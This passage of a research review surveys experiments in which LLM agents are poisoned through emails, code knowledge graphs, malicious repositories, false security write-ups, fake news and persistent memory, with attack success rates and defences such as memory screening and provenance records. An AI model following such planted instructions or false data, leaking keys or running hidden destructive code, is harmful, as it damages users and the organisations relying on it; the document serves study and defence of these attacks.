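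Retrieval offered almost no protection in this experiment. GPT-4o leaked the keys in 80% of runs with a real search and in 58% when the researchers put the instruction directly into the team's context. The difference may be partly chance, because there were only ten questions and the results varied considerably between repetitions. The attacker also knew each question in advance and sent a separate email for it.

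GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Chang and colleagues tested no newer models in this workflow, so their figures can't be applied to current assistants. *INFUSE* (2026), a separate benchmark of planted instructions, covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs on long tasks. More capable models were not automatically more resistant, and models rarely refused the planted instructions explicitly. Because *INFUSE* uses different tasks, it doesn't show how often a newer model would leak keys in Chang and colleagues' mailbox workflow.

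### False facts in a knowledge graph of code

An agent can also make a bad decision without obeying any planted instruction. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a knowledge graph that a company uses to describe its software. The graph records how about 42 million entities, including functions and software packages, depend on one another. Agents query it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

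Any authenticated user of these tools could write to the graph, because all users shared a database connection without individual permissions. An outsider would have to trick such a user into running a query or compromise the software that fills the graph. Changes to the graph bypassed the review that changes to the code would receive.

In the main experiment, the researchers added entries for three functions to the graph, and the functions appeared to form one chain. One of them, which did not exist in the real code, supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. This would prevent SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. The agent replied that it couldn't confirm any protection when it used the original graph, but concluded that the risk appeared to be under control when the graph included the false entries.

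Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran this test 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One run timed out, and the agent accepted the false claim in all 269 others. In a second test, false entries advertised a fake new version of a software package, and the agents accepted it in all 270 runs.

These results depend on several choices in the experiment. The agents could consult only the graph. In the main runs, the tool returned the false entries whatever the agent searched for, although repeating the test on a live database gave similar results. The researchers also counted six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as acceptance even though those answers included caveats. Without those six, the model's acceptance rate was 80%.

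The wording of the question mattered most. The 100% rate came from asking whether the code was protected against SQL injection, which invites a yes or no. When the researchers instead asked for a general analysis of the code's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were often less willing to commit to a conclusion, and had not necessarily recognised the false entries.

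Results also depended on the content of the false entries. Entries with suspicious names worked on none of the three models tested. Entries that presented obviously insecure code as standard practice succeeded in at most 20% of runs, because the models could detect the insecure code without checking where it came from.

GPT-5.1 never accepted the false entries when the researchers pasted them into its prompt, but it always accepted them when a tool returned them. Two other models accepted them almost every time in both cases. Testing a model by pasting documents into its prompt can therefore miss a weakness that appears when the model works as an agent.

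Access to the source code largely prevented the error. When a search tool showed that the cleaning function wasn't there, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the graph's claim in none of their ten runs each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid runs. These samples are small, and the search tool's results contradicted the claim unusually clearly. In another test, the agent searched work records that didn't mention the function. Like Salesforce's search agents, it treated the missing support as unimportant, saying that not every code change appears in those records.

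All these tests end when the agent reaches a conclusion. Harm would occur only if a developer or another agent then released the unprotected code or installed the fake package. The researchers did not test human analysts, who might make the same mistake if they saw only the same graph.

### Poisoned repositories and coding agents

Coding agents routinely run the files they retrieve. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 136 clean software repositories in nine programming languages and gave agents realistic tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up the project. They then hid malicious code in copies of the repositories. An agent that failed to notice this code could run it as part of its normal work.

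This only requires the agent to build or test the project without spotting the problem, which a human developer could also do. Unlike planted claims and planted instructions, it doesn't require the agent to believe a false statement or obey a command in a document.

The hidden code was meant to send out private data, destroy files, change security settings or leave a backdoor for later access. The researchers ran the tests in isolation with dummy data and checked automatically whether the harmful effect had occurred. Unlike the knowledge graph study, this experiment therefore measured completed actions.

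| Coding agent | Model | Send out data | Destroy files | Change settings | Leave a backdoor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent | V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 384 of 536 combinations of repository, agent and purpose (71.6%). But the attacker could test a poisoned repository on the target agent, see why it failed and try again. Yang and colleagues needed 3,855 trials for these 384 successes, about ten for each. The 71.6% is therefore the chance that a persistent attacker eventually finds a version that works. When the researchers made a single attempt without studying the target, they succeeded in sending out data in 2.9% of cases and never destroyed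 files.

An outsider usually can't rehearse against a company's own setup but can practise on a publicly available coding agent. The researchers therefore also tested the 384 successful repositories on agents other than the ones used to develop them. Repositories designed to destroy files succeeded in 63% of these tests, those designed to send out data in 59%, those designed to change settings in 44%, and those designed to leave a backdoor in 36%. Every repository had already worked against one agent, so these rates don't apply to an untested attack.

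These results depended more on the model than on the agent software. Switching models within the same software changed the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while switching software with the same model changed it by at most 9.1 points. Opus 4.8 stayed below 30% in all the software tested, while V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 were always above 49%.

Newer or larger models were not consistently safer. In comparable tests, the rate fell from 55.7% with GLM-5.2 to 28.4% with GLM-5.3, but it was higher with DeepSeek's V4-Pro (61.4%) than with V4-Flash (53.6%). A company that upgrades its model would need to repeat these tests to find out whether its agent is more secure.

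### Which applications are most exposed

The success rates aren't directly comparable across applications because the researchers gave the attackers different advantages. A better comparison looks at who can write to each system's store and what its agent can do without approval.

| Application | Who could write to the store | What the agent could do | What the experiment measured |
|---|---|---|---|
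| Driving | Whoever hosts or supplies the past cases | Control the car | Harmful outcomes, such as a collision |
| Health records | Whoever hosts or supplies the past cases | Query and change patient data | Harmful changes to the data |
| Email assistant | Anyone who knows the address | Send email and run code | Emails sent and keys leaked |
| Code knowledge graph | Users of the graph's tools, and anyone who compromises its data supply | Advise on security and packages | The agent's conclusion |
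| Coding agent | Maintainers and contributors, or the publisher of a project the user downloads | Edit files and run commands | Completed harmful actions |

Email assistants and coding agents appear most exposed to outsiders. Anyone can send an email, which is how the EchoLeak attack reached a deployed assistant. Anyone can also publish a software project, but an attacker must then get someone to use it. Alternatively, the attacker can try to persuade the maintainers of an existing project to accept a change. Both kinds of agent may have tools that can cause immediate harm.

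Driving and health-record agents could cause more serious harm, but the evidence that outsiders could attack them in this way is weaker. AgentPoison requires access to the store and a trigger in the request, and the researchers tested it on models that are now old. The knowledge graph falls between these cases. Fewer people can write to it, but one false entry can mislead every developer whose agent consults it.

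Limiting what an agent can do helps even when the model fails to recognise an attack. In the mailbox experiment, the assistant needed a search tool to summarise some emails for the user, but it didn't need to run code. Without that ability, it could not have run the code that leaked the keys, however persuasive the email. The travel assistant needs its expenses tool to file claims, but the tool can reject amounts above the real limit. Coding agents are harder to restrict in this way because they usually have to run the project's code.

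## Security agents and the claims an agent can check

When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let agents search the source code as well as the knowledge graph, the agents largely stopped treating a nonexistent function as real. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested a wider range of false claims by planting false technical write-ups in an AI security agent's knowledge base. The agent generally rejected claims it could check and accepted those it couldn't. The pattern is plausible, but the sample was small and the researchers devised their categories of claims after seeing results.

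### The write-ups, the challenges and the models

Security agents look for weaknesses in software, investigate incidents and test defences. Blogs, forums and code repositories often describe a new weakness before reliable guidance is widely available, so an agent that needs current information has to use sources that almost anyone can write to. *AuthRank* (2025) describes the same problem in public threat intelligence feeds (reports about attackers and their methods), where an adversary can easily add false reports. An agent that relies on a false write-up might tell a company that a dangerous weakness is harmless.

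Park and colleagues' knowledge base held 8,651 write-ups, which the agent searched by keyword and by embedding. The tests covered 11 real vulnerabilities and 11 practice challenges from the training site Dreamhack, each built with a deliberate weakness to find. Most write-ups of the Dreamhack challenges are in Korean, so few English-language documents could compete with a false one. The researchers ran two generations of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated selected challenges with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

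An agent counted as having adopted a write-up only if its strategy depended on a claim unique to that write-up, not if it merely mentioned the claim.

### Trials with and without retrieval

In one set of trials, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge's files. Like the conditioned ASRs in earlier experiments, these trials measure what happens after retrieval. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 both rejected some of the write-ups and both adopted others. Only Opus 4 adopted the rest.

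Park and colleagues also compared models from different companies. Claude adopted the false write-up in 5 of 5 challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini each did so in 9 of 9. Across the nine challenges, the agents dismissed a real weakness in four, pursued a false lead in three and reasoned wrongly about the right weakness in two.

These perfect scores depend on there being no correct write-up to compete with the false one. The researchers also ran only selected challenges on the other companies' models. The 23 adoptions therefore show that the problem isn't specific to Claude, but they aren't an estimate of how often an agent would go wrong with an ordinary knowledge base.

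In the other trials, the agent had to find the write-up itself. The researchers planted it in a private copy of the knowledge base, withheld correct write-ups where necessary and let the agent search and use its tools. When the attack succeeded, the planted write-up had ranked at or near the top of the search results. When it failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. In one challenge, the agent rejected the false claim after finding code that contradicted it. In another, it adopted a false claim about an external component that it couldn't inspect. Park and colleagues don't report how many of these full trials succeeded, so there is no overall attack success rate to compare with results for other agents.

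### Three classes of claim

Park and colleagues explain their results by asking what evidence the agent could use to refute a claim. Let *S* be the material available to the agent, such as files and settings, and *K* the model's knowledge from training. The class of a claim *c* is then:

$$
\text{class}(c)=\begin{cases}
\text{checkable from material at hand} & \text{if } S \text{ settles } c\\
\text{checkable from the model's knowledge} & \text{if } S \text{ does not settle } c \text{ but } K \text{ does}\\
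\text{outside behaviour} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose an office assistant can open a spreadsheet of travel costs, and someone has planted three false claims in the documents it searches.

| Class | Invented false claim | How the assistant could check it | Park and colleagues' finding for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material at hand | The March costs in the spreadsheet add up to 9,000 francs | Open the spreadsheet and add them up | Agents almost never adopted the claim |
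| Model's knowledge | The spreadsheet program counts Saturdays as working days by default | Recall how the program works | The result depended on the model |
| Outside behaviour | The bank's system rejects payment files with more than 500 rows | It can't, without access to the bank's system or its documentation | Agents almost always adopted the claim |

A claim's class depends on the agent as well as the claim. If the assistant could send the bank a test file, it could check the row limit directly. A newer model might already know the limit from the bank's published documentation. Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted, which Park and colleagues attribute to better knowledge. Better knowledge doesn't help with a private system whose behaviour nobody has published. None of the agents tried to check exactly which software version was running or to test its behaviour.

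### Eleven real vulnerabilities

The researchers then tested Opus 4.6 on 11 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Three were well known before the model's training data ended, and eight became public afterwards.

| Vulnerabilities | Number tested | Number for which Opus 4.6 adopted the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented (Jenkins, Log4j, Spring) | 3 | 0 |
| After the training data ended, except Redis | 7 | 7 |
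| Redis, also after the training data ended | 1 | 0 |

An earlier model had accepted the false claim about Redis, a database system. Opus 4.6 rejected it based on knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts. A model with enough knowledge of the software can therefore sometimes reject a false claim about a vulnerability it has never encountered.

The sample is small, but the difference between old and new vulnerabilities is unlikely to be chance. The agent adopted seven of the eight false claims about new vulnerabilities and none of the three about old ones. If age made no difference, all three old ones would escape in only about 2% of random arrangements:

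$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{11}{3}}=\frac{4}{165}\approx0.024$$

The evidence for the three classes is weaker. Park and colleagues sorted the real vulnerabilities into classes partly by whether the agent adopted the claim. After Opus 4.6 rejected the Redis claim, they put Redis in the class that depends on the model's knowledge. If the model had rejected another of the new claims, they might have reclassified that one too. The finding that the agent adopted every claim about outside behaviour is therefore partly a result of how they classified the claims. A stronger test would have people classify many more claims before any model sees them.

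One practice challenge also fits the classification poorly. Park and colleagues list its false claim as one about outside behaviour, and Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted the false write-up in the cross-model runs. But in the full trial, the agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it, so the claim would count as checkable from material at hand. An agent may still adopt a false claim if it doesn't look at the evidence available to it.

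### Prompting the agent to verify

Park and colleagues next added an instruction to separate claims the agent could verify from those that depended on behaviour it couldn't see. They tested this on five challenges with claims about outside behaviour. Adoption fell from 100% to 0% in four and to about 0% in the fifth. The agents marked the false claims as unverified and returned to a strategy based on the source code.

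The prompt helped because the agents could check the source code. It can't supply missing evidence. If the office assistant has no other information about the bank's row limit, the prompt might lead it to say the limit is unconfirmed, but it still wouldn't know the real one.

The researchers didn't test whether the prompt also made agents set aside correct write-ups. That could be a serious problem, as Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found with a different prompt, which asked three models to review their conclusions critically without naming a specific threat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns in every run, whether the data was false or clean. The rates for false and clean data were also identical for GPT-5-mini (96.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.3%), so the prompt didn't help the models tell the two apart.

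Other verification prompts have worked less well. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that instructing agents to independently verify tool results had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning but accepted the false data. In Dahal and Xiong's single-shot experiment, a warning about unreliable evidence increased endorsement of the false claim.

Zhu and colleagues tested a verification prompt on DeerFlow, an open deep-research system. Depending on the model, 60% to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion without the prompt, and 37% to 57% did with it. The system could search the live web for contradictory evidence, so a shortage of evidence doesn't explain all the remaining failures.

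The researchers also had a second agent check each finished report claim by claim. For two of the three models, combining the prompt with the second agent worked best. For Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports still endorsed the false conclusion when both were used, compared with 57% or 58% when only one was. The second agent searched the same documents as the system it was checking, including the misleading ones, so it could repeat the original mistake.

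An independent source of evidence can help much more. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested small open models that classified network traffic from the outputs of four detection tools. When three tools gave the same wrong answer, the models were right at most 13% of the time. Zhang then added a check that compared the raw traffic with known examples. The faulty tools couldn't influence this check, and accuracy rose to between 84% and 88%.

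That check was more accurate on its own than with the language models, classifying the test traffic correctly in every condition. A real check would rarely be so reliable. When Zhang introduced errors into the check's reference data, they carried over to the combined system, so a company that relies on such a check has to protect it too.

### Retrieving from several sources

Park and colleagues also had the agent retrieve and compare several documents. They report, without giving figures, that this substantially reduced adoption when the knowledge base contained correct competing write-ups, which fits the results of RAG Security Bench. Retrieving more documents didn't solve the problem when no correct write-up existed.

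Several documents may also come from only one source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. They then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models had no relevant knowledge and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones.

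| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used the information about the shared source. An agent that retrieves several pages would therefore need information about each page's sources and a model that can use it.

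Park and colleagues point out that restricting an agent to established sources works well for old vulnerabilities. For new ones, it would remove the recent information that makes the agent useful. They recommend that a system seek more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends mainly on a claim it can't verify.

### Medicine, law and finance

Studies in other fields offer only a rough test because they didn't sort false claims into these classes. They suggest that the available evidence matters in those fields too, but that models can fail even when they have good evidence.

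Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, asked 21 models to choose which of two clinical guideline excerpts to trust for a particular patient. One was genuine and the other was a copy with one misleading change. In 10,500 choices, the models picked the altered copy 40.6% of the time. A model can find the difference by comparing the excerpts, but not which version is correct, so choosing correctly probably depends mostly on its medical knowledge. Accuracy varied from 44% to 78.2% across models, which fits that explanation.

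The order of the excerpts also affected the models' accuracy, and Park and colleagues' classification can't explain that effect. The models were right 82.3% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first, but only 36.7% when the altered copy did. They had no tools, so an agent that could look up the original guideline might do better.

Medical models can also accept false advice in a patient's records. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. In one case, the recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

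Outside the laboratory, a Swedish team began publishing blog posts and preprints about an invented disease, "bixonimania", in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were treating it as real. There was probably almost no competing evidence, since nobody else had reason to write about a disease that didn't exist. But at least one preprint stated that it was entirely made up, so a careful reader could have rejected it from the text alone. The chatbots may have learned the claim in training instead of retrieving it, so the case isn't clear evidence about corpus poisoning.

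Legal agents can often check a claim against the text of a law. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on EU data protection law and a national civil code. They found high error rates when a question contained a false assumption that the system should have rejected. These assumptions came from the questions, not from planted documents, but the results suggest that access to the law doesn't guarantee that a system will check claims against it properly.

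Legal agents also need access to commercial databases to check some claims. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked models to find errors in legal citations in *Who Checks the Citations?* and noted that agents without this access were at a disadvantage. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have to investigate many false alarms. GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

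In finance, an agent often has to act on news before anyone can confirm it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested false reports on a trading agent across 15 US stocks. The reports changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials on average, compared with 14% for planted instructions. They argue that an agent can't tell from the text alone whether such a report is genuine, so it needs to know where the report came from or compare it with market data.

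That resembles Park and colleagues' class of claims about outside behaviour, but the agent didn't accept every false report. The false reports succeeded 34% to 87% of the time, depending on the stock. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another experiment, AutoRedTrader, in which 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. An agent that can't disprove a report may still have other reasons not to act on it.

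## Experiments on agents that keep a memory

When an agent with a memory saves something false that it has read, it may retrieve the note in a later task and treat it as its own experience. In experiments, most memory systems saved planted text almost every time. How often the text changed later behaviour varied far more, from never to more than half the time.

### How a false address gets into memory

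Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe agent memory with two operations. A session is one task, which the agent starts with an empty context. The record of session *t*, written τ<sub>t</sub>, contains the user's request x<sub>t</sub>, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final reply. After each session, an update *U* combines this record with the old memory. Before each session, a retrieval step ρ selects the memories that bear on the new request:

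$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)\qquad\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

The initial memory M<sub>0</sub> is empty, and the model receives the retrieved memories c<sub>t</sub> together with the request. Depending on the system, the update may copy the record, summarise it, extract facts from it or merge it with older notes. Tool results are part of the record, so text from a stranger's web page enters the update alongside the user's words.

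Suppose an online directory still lists the old address of a company's printer supplier. Even without an attack, the company's assistant could save that address to its memory and use it in later tasks.

| Session | Request | Retrieved from memory | What the assistant does | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the supplier's opening hours | Nothing | Reads the directory and reports the correct hours | The hours and the old address |
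| 2 | Make a contact sheet for the office | The note from session 1 | Puts the old address on the sheet | A second note with the old address |
| 3 | Book a courier to return a faulty printer | Both notes | Sends the printer to the old address | A record of the booking |

The answer in session 1 was correct, so the employee had no reason to check anything. By session 3, the assistant had two notes that agreed, but both came from the same page. If someone had corrected the address in the directory after session 1, the printer would still have gone to the wrong place.

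MemoryDojo distinguishes persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves a later entry that also contains the planted text. Session 3 involves both.

### Saving, retrieving and acting in MemoryDojo

MemoryDojo is a benchmark of 155 task sequences, each with 3 to 60 tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks belong to one field (office work, travel, banking or team chat). Another 31 mix the four fields, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a memory that already holds earlier conversations. The researchers planted an instruction in one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The instruction called for an action such as transferring $10 or recommending a particular hotel.

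The table gives results for five memory systems on the single-field sequences, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. The second column is a percentage of runs, and the other percentages are of tasks after the session with the planted instruction.

| Memory system and what it retrieves | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM: linked notes on whole sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
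| Graphiti: facts from a knowledge graph | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Letta: a core memory that is always present, plus search results | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0: extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Memora: facts linked to the original sessions | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM, 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.210.

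Four of the systems saved the instruction in nearly every run, so the saving rate is a poor guide to the eventual harm. Graphiti stored it as often as A-MEM but retrieved it much less often. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the full text, but its search returned only short facts that omitted the instruction. Mem0 failed to save the instruction in about 40% of runs, possibly because it lost it while extracting facts.

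The harm also persisted differently in the two systems, which the averages don't show. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the instruction at least once in 45.7% of runs, but in only 21.0% of later tasks. With Letta, it did so in 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of later tasks. Once the agent using Letta had acted on the instruction, it therefore seems to have done so in most of the tasks that followed, probably because it receives the core memory whatever the user asks.

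The researchers next had another model adapt the planted text to each memory system, using feedback from separate practice tasks. The share of later tasks affected rose to 46.3% for Letta and 44.0% for A-MEM, but only to 9.3% for Graphiti. The adapted text often had little immediate effect. With Graphiti, the agent acted on the text in 4.3% of the sessions in which it first read it, but in 30.4% of the later tasks in which the text was retrieved. A security test that stopped after the first session would miss most of these failures.

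The results depended on both the model and the memory system. With the same adapted texts, GPT-5.4-mini acted on the instruction in 48.7% of later tasks with Memora and 0.3% with Graphiti. GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the text from Letta in every later task but acted on it in only 15.1%.

### When the memory already holds other conversations

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. For the last 31 sequences, the researchers first filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations. The table compares these sequences with the same mixed-field tasks run from an empty memory.

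| Memory system | Retrieved, empty start | Retrieved, filled memory | Acted on, empty start | Acted on, filled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

RAG Security Bench found a similar effect when it added correct documents to a corpus. In this experiment, the added conversations were everyday chats from another benchmark, so they mostly competed with the planted text for retrieval without contradicting it. Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no harmful actions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that its existing memories influenced what entered the core memory. A company therefore can't choose the safest memory system from tests that start with an empty memory.

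Low rates per task can still add up over a run. With Memora and a filled memory, the agent acted on the instruction at least once in 45.2% of runs.

### Poisoned emails and calendar invitations

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) reports on AI office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. The attacker could send messages but couldn't access the assistants' memory or influence the user's later requests. Each assistant first processed a simulated working week of 32 harmless emails and invitations. It then received a malicious message and, later, an ordinary request to which that message was relevant.

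The researchers ran 16 such scenarios five times each, with five memory systems and four models. On average, the assistants saved the malicious content in about 98% of trials. They retrieved it in about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in as few as 57% with the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The content changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60% of cases, a rate Torres and colleagues describe as activation after retrieval. If it covers only trials in which the assistant retrieved the content, the rate over all trials would be somewhat lower.

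The 60% is far above the 8% to 21% in MemoryDojo's first table, largely because Torres and colleagues made one request per trial and chose it to match the planted content, whereas MemoryDojo counts every later task, relevant or not. In its mixed sequences with A-MEM, the agent acted on the instruction in 22.3% of later tasks from the field the attacker had targeted and 3.5% of those from other fields.

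Some of the malicious emails gave false information, such as a new address for a colleague, which seems natural when the agent has been asked to email that colleague. Filters designed to catch planted instructions performed poorly on such messages. One flagged none of the malicious emails, and another, which used ChatGPT, flagged 85% of those phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as information or polite requests.

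*Hidden in Memory* found similarly high rates for false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them, and when models retrieved one, they took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations.

### From direct access to public web pages

AgentPoison, an earlier attack on memory, required an attacker who could add entries to the store directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that doesn't need this access. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests, but all users share the agent's memory. The attacker tries to make the agent confuse two items, for example by returning one patient's prescription when a user asks about another's. The agents saved the malicious record in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8% of later tests.

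These tests also began with almost empty memories. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital data set but stayed above 80% on another hospital data set and on a shopping task. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack with six correct memories already stored, two of them about the patient in question. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.9% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama still accepted nearly all the malicious records but didn't act on them. The retest used only one pair of patients and one question, so the size of the drop may differ in other cases.

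In Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* (2025), the malicious content arrives in a document, such as the introductory file of a software project. Ten of the 110 records in the agent's memory were poisoned, and they accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals across 12 ordinary requests. The experiment didn't measure how often the agent copied the unsafe methods in those records. Srivastava and He also assumed that the agent would run code it found in the document.

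In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could only publish web pages. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent saved its raw history to memory, but in about 15% or fewer when it condensed its experience before saving it. For agents that search their memory, the researchers ran 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the malicious page, then 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Torres and colleagues object that an attack relying on so much repetition would fail against a memory system that removes duplicates.

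### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard, a defence from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, looks for memories that lead the agent to an unusual conclusion. The model reasons about the request once for each retrieved memory m<sub>i</sub>, using that memory alone. The defence then scores how far each line of reasoning departs from the others, d<sub>i</sub>, and keeps only the memories below a threshold θ:

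$$M_{\text{kept}}=\{m_i : d_i\le\theta\}$$

If four notes from past deliveries give the supplier's current address and one gives the old address, A-MemGuard is likely to discard the one with the old address. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before acting on similar plans.

Wei and colleagues report that the defence cut attack success by more than 95%, with what they call a minimal loss of usefulness, and that it kept the highest accuracy on harmless tasks among the defences they compared. The reduction was smaller, at more than 60%, for attacks in which the agent itself had saved the malicious content, as happens when the attacker has no direct access to the memory.

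The method assumes that most memories are sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method fails once consistent forgeries outnumber genuine entries. If the agent retrieves only one memory, it has nothing to compare that memory with, and the version that *MemForm* (2026) adapted for its tests skips the check. A genuine change could also cause trouble, because if the supplier really moved, the first note with its new address would disagree with all the old ones.

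A-MemGuard, as Wei and colleagues published it, runs a separate round of reasoning for every retrieved memory, which adds computation to each request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a throughput loss of about 15%, but it describes A-MemGuard as a check on new entries, so the figure may not apply to the published method. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes a filter that checks each entry once, before the system saves it, and takes about two milliseconds.

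### Controls on what an agent may save

Torres and colleagues tested three policies for deciding what to save. The loosest asks a model whether an item will be useful. The middle one asks it to score usefulness *u*, trust *r*, type of content *t* and origin *o*, each from 0 to 1, and saves the item only if:

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad t(1-o)<0.6$$

An instruction has a *t* of 1, and contact details have a *t* of 0.1. An unknown source has an *o* of 0, so an instruction from one scores 1 on the second test and the policy rejects it. The supplier's old address scores only 0.1. If the model rates the address as essential (*u* = 1) but completely untrustworthy (*r* = 0), the first score is 0.6 and the policy still saves it. The rule guards against planted instructions but does little to stop a false address that looks useful.

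The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the item contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A second model then checks for signs that the item manipulated the first. Under this policy, assistants running on three of the models saved an average of 15% of the malicious items, but those running on Llama 3.1 8B saved 77%. Checking memories again on retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

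The defence reduced usefulness only slightly for most combinations. With A-MEM, answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the reference, and the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered that score by 0.01 to 0.04. ExpeL, a system that stores past attempts as examples, lost more as the policies became stricter, and Llama blocked many legitimate items even with the loosest policy. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, so attacks could succeed more often if they did.

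Simpler checks can flag many more harmless requests. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might carry a risk, it caught 123 of 135 malicious requests on one hospital data set but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. A prompt written for that attack caught 131 of the 135, but none of the 135 malicious requests to the shopping agent. Sunil and colleagues had a similar problem with trust scores, because a threshold could either reject every entry or let subtle attacks through.

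### Records of origin and deletion

A memory entry can accurately summarise a poisoned page. *MemLineage* (2026) argues that nobody can recognise such an entry from its content alone, and proposes signing entries, giving them trust labels, and recording the material from which the agent derived each one. In the supplier example, the second note would link to the first, and the first to the directory. The assistant could then check the address with the supplier before sending the printer.

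A signed entry can still be false. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry, and an attacker may have taken over that component. The paper proposes checking entries against what the agent did. This would expose an invented success but not the supplier's old address, which the assistant did read in the directory. Srivastava and He also propose signing the agent's own successful experiences, but they didn't test the idea, so the number of memories it would lose is unknown.

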